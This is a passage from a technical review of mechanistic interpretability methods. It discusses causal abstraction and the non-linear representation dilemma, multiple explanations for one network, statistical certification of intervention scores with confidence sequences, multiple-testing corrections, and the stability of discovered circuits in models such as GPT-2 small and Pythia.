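Sutter and colleagues repeated the indirect-object test at different stages of training in the 410-million-parameter model, which starts to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. The equality networks showed a similar pattern.

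An IIA score reflects both what the network computes and what the map computes. If a simpler map becomes sufficient, the network is probably doing more of the computation. Reporting IIA for maps of increasing complexity is therefore more informative than one high score from a flexible map.

But nobody has a principled rule for how complex a map may be. A simple map can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, while a complex one can fit almost any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers never settled a similar debate about probes, where the concern was that a powerful probe can compute a concept by itself. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results on Pythia more convincing but say they can't justify this formally. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's task accuracy, so they may also have supplied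 part of the answer.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass even without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit.

They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran each part of the network on its own, and 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron so that the gates matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

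They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate values. Both formulas passed with an IIA of 100%, and together they had 159 minimal mappings onto the network.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced these numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

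These counts exaggerate how many different explanations there are. In another XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed the interchange tests. Two of them were

NOT(A AND B) AND (A OR B)

NOT((A AND B) OR NOT(A OR B))

These formulas describe the same computation. They use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's value stands for a statement or its negation. The other two formulas add a redundant step.

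Many of the gate interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit, a neuron could be interpreted as either an OR gate or a copy of the first of its two incoming signals. The two interpretations give different outputs only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1. But the first signal is 0 only if both of the circuit's inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only if both are 0, so no input produces this combination.

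Some of the ambiguity is real, however. In the same network, either of two neurons could carry "A or B", and the tests gave no reason to prefer one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence can narrow the explanations to a group without identifying one member, so it is safer to claim only what the surviving explanations share. For example, Méloux and colleagues list eight mappings for three of the four formulas. All eight use the same neuron for "both inputs are 1" or its negation, so that neuron's role is better supported than any complete formula.

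*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a more general reason for this ambiguity. Exact agreement between two models under matching interventions doesn't settle where the network represents each variable, because an invertible recoding of the network preserves that agreement. The paper therefore also considers which block of the network corresponds to each variable. Giving each variable its own block isn't enough to avoid Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because the map Sutter and colleagues use also gives each variable its own coordinate, so researchers still need a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

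### Are linear maps a solution?

Many researchers already restrict the map to a rotation, as in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026). A rotation can't send each swapped combination to an independently chosen destination, so the construction in the proof doesn't work.

Linear searches also fail in practice for some hypotheses. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a subspace that stores the carry in four-digit arithmetic problems. In two versions of a language model, swapping the best subspace produced the predicted answer for only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 held-out pairs. Accuracy was also low (3.1% and 9.4%) on the pairs used to select the subspace, so the failure wasn't just overfitting. The models may not store the carry in such a subspace, or the search may have missed it.

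Linear maps also identified the right algorithm in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained for the purpose. But the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which favoured linear maps, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces linear representations.

The case for linear maps depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite many variables that researchers have found in linear subspaces of language models, and they know of no causal variable that a large pretrained model represents non-linearly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most of the searches they cite assumed linearity and could hardly have found a non-linear representation.

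Non-linear representations do occur in smaller networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. When a symbol appears in two positions, both occurrences lie along the same line, so swapping a linear subspace can't change one without the other. A linear test could therefore reject a correct explanation of these networks.

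Linearity doesn't rule out false positives either. Makelov and colleagues used ordinary DAS to find an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. Linearity also doesn't make an explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found multiple explanations using only groups of neurons.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter condition. It defines a network's representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so a map can't magnify tiny differences between activations. This makes it harder for a map to rely on information that the network barely encodes, but the paper notes that more than one alignment can exist between the same two models.

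### Testing new inputs and untrained networks

Another reply is that a real alignment should work on inputs that researchers didn't use to find it. Ordinary held-out data isn't enough, because Sutter and colleagues' maps scored 100% in randomly initialised language models on held-out sentences that reused names from the maps' training data. When the researchers tested entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did fairly well. The alignment with the random model therefore seems to have depended on particular names.

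Sutter and colleagues also had trouble training a map for a third equality-task algorithm, which stores the first object and computes everything else later. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist, but the ones they trained scored about 50%. A non-linear map scored over 99% on its training data when there were 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. It could memorise the small set but wasn't flexible enough to fit the large one.

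In these experiments, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for two of the three equality algorithms, so researchers can't rely on false alignments being hard to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even reversible networks couldn't learn the maps whose existence the theorem guarantees, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is a useful control if both tests use the same kind of map. On the indirect-object task, an eight-layer map scored about 100% on both networks, so its score was no evidence that the trained network had learned the algorithm. Linear maps scored much higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find.

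This control shows whether training made a difference, but not which algorithm the trained network uses. In the networks with a known algorithm, non-linear maps gave both the right algorithm and its rival nearly perfect scores on held-out inputs. Researchers therefore need to test at least one plausible rival with the same kind of map. If the rival scores equally well, the test hasn't distinguished between the two algorithms.

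### Treating the map as part of the claim

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is useless. In their view, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, so the claim "this network implements algorithm A" is incomplete. Specifying the class, as in "this network implements algorithm A under rotations of its first layer", gives researchers a claim they can test and that may be false.

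They illustrate the issue with two circuits for the equality task. The stepwise circuit checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The direct circuit checks whether the first pair matches but computes the final answer from all four objects at once, without ever computing whether the second pair matches. That can still be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the result for the first pair equals the final answer. An invertible recoding therefore turns the direct circuit into the stepwise one.

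The recoding makes interventions more complicated. A researcher can make the stepwise circuit treat the first pair as matching by setting one value. Getting the same effect in the direct circuit requires setting the value for the first pair and changing the rule for the final answer so that it depends only on whether the second pair matches.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the direct circuit implements the stepwise algorithm in a minimal sense, because someone who knows the recoding can produce every effect the algorithm predicts. But this control is weak when the map is unrestricted. In the 16-state example, the intervention succeeded because the researcher already knew that algorithm A predicted "true" and sent (3, 2) to state 5 only because that state produces "true".

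They don't think every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after more training. They cite a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues used linear maps to find causal variables, then used those variables to predict how models would perform on changed versions of a task. For example, a model that had to decide whether a price fell within a range might see the price in a different currency.

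Prediction is a stronger test than alignment because the map can't be adjusted to fit answers the researcher doesn't yet have. But it doesn't determine which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks. A researcher should therefore choose the class of maps before seeing the results and report the score alongside the scores for an untrained network and a rival algorithm.

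## How precisely do interventions measure an effect?

Comparing an explanation's score with those of a rival algorithm and an untrained network is useful only if the differences exceed the sampling error. Researchers can rarely test every input and every intervention, so a reported score of 97% is usually an estimate from a sample. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in statistics, that many findings in mechanistic interpretability rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement. Asiaee (2026) proposes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* to treat each score as a population average and report an interval around it.

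### A score as an average

The general form is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

where X is an input, I is an intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. D is the distribution of inputs and Π the distribution of interventions. The average θ is the estimand.

For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), X is the base input, and I specifies which variable to swap and which source input supplies its value. Y is 1 if the network and the high-level model give the same output and 0 otherwise. For activation patching, X is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, I is the set of components to restore, and Y is the recovery score, which Asiaee clips to the range from 0 to 1. If a researcher always restores the same heads, Π contains a single intervention.

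Changing D or Π changes the claim, even if the network and the explanation stay the same. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, in which a network gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The high-level model has two variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, for 32 tests in total. The network fails six of them, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. But in eight of the tests, the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network is certain to pass. IIA is 18/24, or 75%, without those eight tests, and 100% on those eight alone.

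These three figures have no sampling error, because a researcher can run all 32 tests. They differ because they are averages over different interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore include a probability distribution over interventions in their definition of IIA, while Méloux and colleagues weight every pair of inputs equally.

How researchers combine recovery scores also affects what they estimate. In an invented example, the clean and corrupted runs differ by 4.0 on one prompt, and a patch restores 3.6, a recovery of 90%. On another prompt, the runs differ by only 0.1, and the patch adds 0.5, a recovery of 500%. The two percentages average 295%. Clipping the larger one to 100% before averaging gives 95%, and dividing the total restored by the total difference gives 100%.

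When Miller and colleagues scored the indirect-object circuit prompt by prompt, a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. The published score of 87% comes from dividing one average by another, and averaging the per-prompt percentages instead gives a much higher figure. Clipping limits the influence of extreme scores, but it also counts a patch that overshoots fivefold as a perfect one.

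An average can also hide how the scores are spread. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which an intervention has at least some minimum effect. Coverage is itself an average of scores that are 0 or 1, so the same statistical methods apply to it.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a researcher decides in advance to run n independent tests and finds an average score of θ̂. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true average θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

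θ̂ ± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689. A half-width of 0.05 therefore requires

n ≥ 3.689 / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8

or 738 tests. Halving the half-width takes four times as many. The formula needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed, only that they lie between 0 and 1, so it allows for the worst case.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent draws from the population in the claim. Wang and colleagues generated their indirect-object prompts from 15 sentence templates. For a claim about new names in those templates, 2,000 prompts give a half-width of about 0.03. But prompts that share a template are not independent for a claim about indirect-object sentences in general. Even if the 15 templates were a random sample of such sentences, the formula with n = 15 would give a half-width of 0.35.

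Surveys have the same problem when each person answers several questions. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) studies surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, and treats respondents rather than answers as the independent units.

### Checking the results early

Researchers often look at results while an experiment is running. They might do so after every 100 swaps and stop once the lower end of the interval passes 90%. The Hoeffding interval doesn't allow for this, because its 95% guarantee applies to one sample size chosen in advance. Each extra check makes it more likely that the experiment will stop on a lucky run of high scores.

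Molitor and colleagues measured how much this raises the false-alarm rate of a standard 5% significance test. They simulated surveys in which no feature of a profile had any effect and checked the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. In about 35% of 1,000 simulations, at least one check showed a significant effect. With unlimited checks, the probability of such a false alarm approaches 100%, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) explains for online experiments. Hoeffding intervals are more conservative than these tests, so they would fail less often, but their guarantee no longer holds.

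A confidence sequence solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a probability of at least 95% that all of them contain the true average. A researcher can then look at any time and stop for any reason. The simplest construction divides the permitted error of 5% among all possible sample sizes, so that the interval after n tests is allowed an error of

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

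These errors add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Replacing δ with δ_n in Hoeffding's formula gives the sequence.

The confidence sequence is wider than an interval for a sample size fixed in advance. After 2,000 tests, its half-width is about 0.070 instead of 0.030, and reaching a half-width of 0.05 takes about 4,170 tests instead of 738. More careful constructions give narrower intervals. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) describes one that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. A researcher who is willing to choose the number of tests beforehand and wait for all of them doesn't need a confidence sequence.

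### Betting against a possible average

Hoeffding's formula gives the same width whether the scores are all close to 0.97 or jump between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct confidence sequences that are narrower when the scores vary little.

They imagine a statistician who bets against each possible value m of the average, starting with one unit of money. After n tests, the statistician's capital is

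K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where Y_t is the score on test t and λ_t is the bet. The statistician may use earlier scores to choose each bet but must place it before seeing the next score. If the true average is m, the bets make no money on average, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So if it does reach 20, the researcher can rule out m. The confidence sequence consists of all the values not yet ruled out.

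Suppose every patch recovers exactly 97%, and the researcher wants to rule out an average of 90%. With a constant bet of ½, each test multiplies the capital by 1 + ½ × 0.07 = 1.035, and the capital passes 20 after 88 tests. The Hoeffding sequence needs almost 2,000 tests to reach the same conclusion. If the scores varied more, losses on the low ones would slow the capital's growth.

### Two strengths of intervention on one network

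Asiaee tried both kinds of sequence on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its second hidden layer has 512 units, and the proposed explanations are smaller networks that keep or build only 256. Each test copies the values of a random selection of the 256 units from a run on one image into a run on another, makes the matching change in the original network, and checks whether both networks then name the same digit.

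The swap probability p is the chance that any one unit is copied. At p = 0.5, a test replaces about 128 of the 256 units, and at p = 0.1 it replaces about 26.

| How the 256 units were obtained | Agreement at p = 0.5 | Agreement at p = 0.1 | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1 (Hoeffding) | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
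| Merging units with learned linear formulas | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Keeping units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

A smaller network is certified at 90% here when the lower end of its confidence sequence passes 90%. At p = 0.5, no smaller network came close, and the half-width was 4.6 points after 5,000 tests, so chance can't explain the failure. At p = 0.1, all three networks in the table passed. Whether the claim "This smaller network behaves like the original under intervention" is true therefore depends on p, which a paper might mention only in its methods section.

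Neither setting is obviously right. Copying half the units from another image may create activations that no real image produces, and a failure there may matter little for ordinary runs. Copying a tenth of them may be too easy a test, because the swap may often leave the answer unchanged, and any smaller network that classifies digits well would then agree with the original. Discarding a randomly chosen half of the layer still gave a 90% certificate, which suggests that this test is easy.

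The number of tests needed for certification is a poor measure of the quality of the best explanations. The complete network, with nothing removed, also needed 64 tests with betting. Asiaee limits each bet to ½, so even when the two networks always agree, the capital staked against 90% agreement grows by at most 5% per test and needs at least 62 tests to reach 20. The complete network needed 889 tests with the Hoeffding sequence.

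The choice of disagreement measure also matters. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a measure of whether the predicted digits differed with two measures of how far apart the networks' full outputs were. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, the intervals for all three overlapped. At 0.5, agreement was 67.4% by predicted digit but 57.8% by KL divergence, and those two intervals didn't overlap.

Intervals can also show whether one explanation scores higher than another. Asiaee ran the merged network and the randomly pruned one on the same images and swaps at p = 0.5 and averaged the difference between their scores on each test. This removes the variation caused by some tests being harder than others. The estimated difference was 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding half-width was 6.7 points, too wide to tell which network is better, but the betting half-width was 1.6 points, which supports a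 real difference.

Asiaee tested the guarantee by repeating an evaluation 500 times, checking the results after every 10 tests and stopping as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Hoeffding sequences contained the true average in every run. Betting sequences contained it in 96.6% of runs when designed for 95% confidence, and in 93.0% when designed for 90%. Both types of sequence therefore met the guarantee under this kind of checking, at least for the one explanation tested.

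### Similar certificates for 3 heads and 13

The second set of experiments used the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on the corrupted prompt with a set of heads restored to their clean activations, and averaged the clipped recovery score.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to certify 90% (Hoeffding) | Tests to certify 90% (betting) | Tests to certify 95% (betting) |
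|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | Not within 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | Not within 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the half-width was about 0.070 for the Hoeffding sequences and 0.005 for the betting ones. Three heads failed under the Hoeffding sequences because the number of tests was limited. With the same average, they would have passed after about 2,400 tests.

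In the betting results, restoring three heads recovers more than 90% of the clean behaviour on average, and so does restoring 13. This doesn't show that the three heads explain the behaviour about as well as the 13. The three are the name movers, whose clean activations already include what the earlier heads in the circuit computed, so restoring them also supplies the result of those earlier steps. Miller and colleagues point out that this kind of test has another weakness, because restored activations can pass through connections outside the proposed circuit.

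High recovery also doesn't show that a circuit is complete, meaning it includes everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, that was about as faithful as their full one. But when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind, from both the smaller circuit and the model, the model did much better than the circuit. The smaller circuit has 13 heads, as does the one Asiaee tested. If they are the same 13, which the matching number suggests but doesn't prove, Wang and colleagues had already found that the circuit with the highest recovery in the table was incomplete.

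Completeness is also hard to express as an average. Only a search for the worst sets of heads revealed the large gaps between the full circuit and the model, so a narrow interval around the average gap would have been falsely reassuring. Maleki and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, and suggest that statisticians could help by defining a measure like the share of variance explained by a regression.

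### Looking for failures without changing the question

A researcher who has seen a few failures may want to run more interventions of the same kind, but a plain average would then exaggerate how common failures are. Importance weights correct for this. Asiaee draws most interventions from the target distribution Π and a share α from a second distribution that samples likely failures more often, then multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. For example, if 10% of interventions under Π are of a risky kind that always fails, and no others fail, the true failure rate is 10%. If α is 30% and the second distribution contains only risky interventions, they make up 0.7 × 10% + 30% = 37% of the sample, so the unweighted failure rate is 37%. Each risky intervention has a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, and 37% × 0.27 gives the correct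 rate of 10%. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), here 1.43, so a few tests can't dominate the result.

In Asiaee's experiments, the weights kept the estimates accurate, but targeted sampling didn't reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that a poor explanation scored below 70% took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a good explanation at 90% took a median of 1,217 tests with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with the learning sampler. Each median comes from only five runs, and the learning sampler needed fewer tests in three of the five matched runs on the poor explanation. Targeted sampling may still be useful for collecting failures to study.

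### What more tests can't settle

Asiaee points out that confidence sequences help with estimation, which is measuring a chosen quantity from limited data, but not with identification.

One of Asiaee's own results illustrates the difference. Hard pruning, a fourth way of shrinking the digit network, sets units to zero and removes their connections. At every size below the full network, the pruned network agreed with the original about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. This happened even with 384 of the 512 units kept, a size at which random removal reached 98.8%. There were too many tests for this to be a sampling accident, but we can't tell from them whether the pruning destroyed the computation or the interventions were wrongly matched between the two networks. Only inspecting the networks and the code could answer that.

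More tests wouldn't have settled the disputes over patching and alignment either. Ten times as many prompts would have given Makelov and colleagues a narrower interval around the effect of their MLP direction, but no better evidence that the model normally uses that direction. More swaps with Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps would measure both rival algorithms' scores more precisely, but wouldn't show which algorithm the network uses.

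## How should the tests allow for search and for unstable circuits?

The intervals in the previous section apply to a single score that a researcher chose before collecting the data. Researchers more often test many components and report those with the largest effects, or run an algorithm that searches for a circuit. Searching makes chance findings more likely, and the same algorithm might find a different circuit on other prompts.

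### Searching through many components

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them affects a task and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, about seven (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) will appear to matter. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is over 99.9%. Under the same conditions, testing the 32,000 features of a sparse autoencoder would produce 1,600 false positives on average.

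The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests, so each of the 144 heads must reach a significance level of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Asiaee suggests the same correction for confidence intervals. With Hoeffding's formula, a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 tests for one head chosen in advance, 1,732 tests per head for 144 heads, and 2,813 per feature for 32,000 features. The number of tests per candidate grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

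A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 · k / m

where p_k is the kth smallest p-value and m is the number of tests. It accepts the first k findings. Ten heads out of 144 would all pass if each had a p-value of at most 0.0035, ten times the Bonferroni limit. On average, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false, provided the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. This suits a first scan, where a few false leads do little harm.

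*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that mimic the correlations among them but carry no extra information about the outcome. The method selects an original feature only if it outperforms its copy by a wide enough margin. The guarantee depends on the copies having the right joint distribution, which is hard to estimate for thousands of features. A feature that passes is associated with the outcome, but the model may not use it.

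The simplest remedy is to choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another. If no head has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of 144 independent estimates will still average about 0.26. On new prompts, the estimate for that head will average zero, because the noise that made it the largest doesn't carry over. If the researcher tests five heads on the second set, the correction for multiple testing only has to cover those five tests.

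Testing on a second set of prompts works only if that set is new. If the claim is meant to hold for new sentence templates, prompts that share a template should all go in the same set. A researcher who returns to the test set after each failure, or who tries several layers, metrics or ablation methods on it and reports the best result, has made it part of the search.

Correcting for multiple comparisons and splitting the data do not fix a badly chosen null hypothesis. The dead-salmon study that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* its title was an argument for such correction, but a probe on an untrained network can detect a real association that survives any correction. Likewise, ablating almost any head changes the output slightly, so with enough prompts nearly every head's effect would differ significantly from zero. A more useful test is whether an effect exceeds a stated minimum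 or the effect of comparable components.

### Testing a whole circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied this kind of comparison to four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers. These were the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit in a two-layer model, a "greater-than" circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and a docstring circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

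| Test | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the null is | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Not rejected | None |
| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Not rejected | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge has more effect than removing an irrelevant edge over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any edge | Induction, possibly docstring |
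| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected | All four, though against random circuits of different sizes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected | All four against random circuits from the rest of the model; all but docstring against random circuits from the whole model |

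Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by drawing random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough edges (connections between components). They built 100 for each comparison, so the circuit being tested had to beat at least 96 of them to pass the sufficiency test at the 5% level. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, while the docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

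The minimality test needs examples of irrelevant edges. To get them, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was unnecessary, and measured the effect of removing one of the path's edges. They repeated this at least 1,000 times and applied a Bonferroni correction across the circuit's edges. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's without much loss of faithfulness. The docstring result is unclear because the researchers list that circuit as minimal in the main results but report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from the irrelevant ones.

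In the first three tests, a circuit passes when the data fail to show a problem, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit with large errors in both directions could pass, while one that was slightly worse on every input would fail. A better null hypothesis would be that the circuit differs from the model by more than a stated amount, because passing would then require evidence of similarity.

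Later work has kept the comparison with random circuits. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the 20 highest-ranked edges of each circuit for animacy (whether a noun refers to something living) lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 edges lowered it much less.

Testing edges one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes a circuit that fails if any single component is removed from the smallest circuit that works. The first can be larger if some of its components can be removed only as a group. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) checked every subset of edges in 19 small circuits and found a 12-edge circuit in which three edges were enough. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) disputes the assumption behind many minimality scores that further compression leads to a single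 essential core.

### How much do discovered circuits change?

Shi and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had found. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, instead asked whether the search would find the same circuit again. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement. Their search method, EAP-IG, estimates every edge's effect from gradients, averages the estimates over prompts and keeps the most important edges.

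They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement. They also tried new datasets from the same source, paraphrased prompts and different settings of the method. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average index was 0.56 for bootstrap datasets, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Two circuits of 100 edges each with an index of 0.56 share about 72 edges.

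The table gives some of the results. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Model and task | Jaccard index, bootstrap | Jaccard index, new datasets | Circuit error, bootstrap | Circuit error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
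| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts. But a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size, so the large difference between the two is surprising. Llama's error on the indirect-object task also jumps from 15% to 66%, which is hard to attribute to resampling. The original dataset may have differed from the new ones in size or content. If so, the bootstrap figures overstate how much circuits normally change.

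Changing the method's settings sometimes produced circuits with almost no overlap. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the most typical indirect-object circuit had six edges and another had nine, and they shared only one of their 14 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.071). Both circuits disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of inputs. These results are good evidence that the method is unreliable on this task, but weaker evidence that the model has many different working circuits.

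The researchers also measured exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, without the gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its mean. With the approximation, the standard deviation exceeded the mean for many edges. The average can still be precise, since a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean with 100 independent prompts. The variation matters most for edges near the cutoff, where a small change in the average decides whether an edge is in the circuit.

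When Méloux and colleagues varied many choices at once on the greater-than task, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%. The researchers accept that their measure may miss a stable "functional core" because it counts all edges equally.

### When do different edges mean a different mechanism?

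*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for such a core. The researchers used a copying task in which a model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, then has to predict the target. They sorted words into four groups by how often they appear in the training data, and added a mixed group as a control. For each of the five groups, they ran a search three times in each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The search, ACDC, tests edges one by one and removes an edge if patching it barely changes the output. They used separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing the cutoff and testing the results.

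Circuits from different groups had an average Jaccard index of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same group overlapped only slightly more, by 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search. The overlap between groups is therefore little evidence that models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers then tested each circuit on the other groups' words. On average, accuracy was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on the circuit's own group. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five groups' circuits were enough to match the complete circuits almost exactly. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were in the part shared by all five groups' circuits. The standard induction mechanism was therefore much more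 stable than the full list of edges.

The researchers also report that edges specific to one group helped other groups 81% to 97% as much as they helped that group. This evidence is weak because the edges seem to have included many shared ones. The reported gains equal the entire gap between the fully shared edges and the complete circuits, and the researchers attribute nearly all of that gap to edges shared by at least three groups.

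A further test swapped the residual stream at the last position between runs on words from different groups. In the four larger models, the output matched the answer from the source run at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a group did no better. But these scores came from swaps in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. The swaps show that the groups share a format for the answer, but the model could have computed it differently for each group.

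To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for these two rules. Circuits for one rule scored 99.9% on that rule and 58% on the other, where guessing would score about 50%. The tests can detect a large difference in a small model, though they might miss a subtle one in a language model.

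The word-frequency circuits aren't completely interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer groups scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common groups scored only 72% on rare words. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. Circuits also transferred well in a second task, subject–verb agreement. They scored significantly higher on their own group in only one of the five models, after correction for multiple tests. That advantage of 1.9 percentage points wasn't significant with zero or mean ablation, but the ablation methods didn't differ significantly when compared directly, so the researchers don't conclude that the original advantage was false.

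The results support treating two circuits with different edges as one mechanism if each works on the other's inputs, the part they share accounts for nearly all of their performance, and the same tests can detect a known difference. This conclusion applies only to the connections between components. The circuits could still differ in which token positions they use or in what information a connection carries.

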